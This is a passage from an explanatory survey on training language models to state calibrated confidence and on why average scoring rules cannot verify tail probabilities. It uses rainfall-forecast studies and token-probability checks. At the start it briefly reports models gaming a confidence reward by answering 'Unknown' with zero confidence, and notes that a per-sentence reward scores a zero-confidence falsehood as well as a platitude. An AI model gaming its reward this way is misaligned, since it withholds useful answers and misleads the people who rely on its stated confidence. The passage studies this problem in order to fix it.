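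Models sometimes gamed the rule by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, which a user might prefer to a guess. But a model following this incentive would also withhold answers that had a 60% chance of being right.

Another solution is to keep the confidence reward from influencing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a clipped log reward for the confidence a model states in an answer it has already generated. When Damani and colleagues applied a Brier reward only to the part of the output that followed the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 8 points.

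Long texts contain many claims, so a single confidence value for the whole text is not enough. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and others that assigns a confidence to each sentence and applies a log reward based on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. Without a separate reward for informative content, this reward is highest for obviously true sentences, and a deliberate falsehood with zero confidence scores as well as a platitude with full confidence.

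### How far anyone can check the tail

All these tests use confidence levels that researchers can check with a few thousand questions. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 100,000 trials to occur ten times. Even then, ten occurrences are consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400.

A more basic limitation of average scores is that a forecast can score almost optimally and still have the wrong tail, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Suppose rainfall at some site can never exceed 200 millimeters, and a forecaster mixes the true distribution with a one-in-a-million share of another that reaches 2,000. The forecast's maximum is ten times too high, but its expected log loss is at most about a millionth of a nat above the optimum. Making the share smaller brings the loss as close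 to the optimum as we like without changing the maximum.

Their theorem covers every proper scoring rule, provided that the expected scores are finite. If $G$ is the truth and a forecast mixes in a share $\lambda$ of another distribution $F$, propriety alone limits the excess loss to

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,C$$

where $C$ is the excess loss of forecasting $G$ when $F$ is true. The result applies to any property whose value for a mixture is the larger of the two distributions' values. The highest possible outcome is one such property, and so are the standard measures of how slowly a heavy tail declines. Whether a given token is possible at all also fits this definition, because a mixture allows a token if either part does. An average score therefore cannot establish that a token's true probability is exactly zero instead of merely tiny.

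Some tail forecasts remain testable under the theorem. Brehmer and Strokorb exempt high quantiles, such as the rainfall exceeded on one day in 1,000, and average losses beyond such a quantile. The probability of a specified event is also testable, because stating it accurately gives the best expected Brier and log scores. Testing the total probability of junk tokens is harder in practice because it requires a large enough sample and a decision about what counts as junk. Under the theorem, a model trained with a proper loss can still have a good tail, but a nearly optimal score does not prove that it does.

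*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proves that using several scoring rules at once does not avoid the problem. It proposes two direct checks for numerical forecasts. The first compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with the forecast probability of exceeding it. The second checks whether the sizes of outcomes above the threshold match the forecasts.

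They applied these checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods had average scores within about 1% of each other. The one with the slightly better score gave extreme rain far too low a probability and clearly failed both checks at 10 and 15 millimeters. The other did much better on the checks, though it also showed some signs of error. Rainfall exceeded the highest threshold, 15 millimeters, on about one day in 200, or roughly 400 cases. A threshold exceeded on one day in 10,000 would have given about eight.

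Developers could also build a check for tail calibration into training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the loss, and notes that neither ordinary calibration nor tail calibration implies the other.

The check on sizes does not apply to language models because tokens have no natural order, but the check on frequency does. Frequency is also easier to check in one respect, because each position in a text provides data on thousands of improbable tokens at once. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability near 1 in 10,000 at every position, those tokens should appear about 10,000 times in a million positions, which is enough for a precise comparison. Garcés Arias and colleagues came close to this test when they compared truncated tokens with human text.

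Such a pool can hide large errors that cancel. If half of those 100 tokens are impossible and the other half occur 1 time in 5,000, the pool is still perfectly calibrated. Pooling can also hide errors on unfamiliar inputs, because those inputs contribute few of the million positions.
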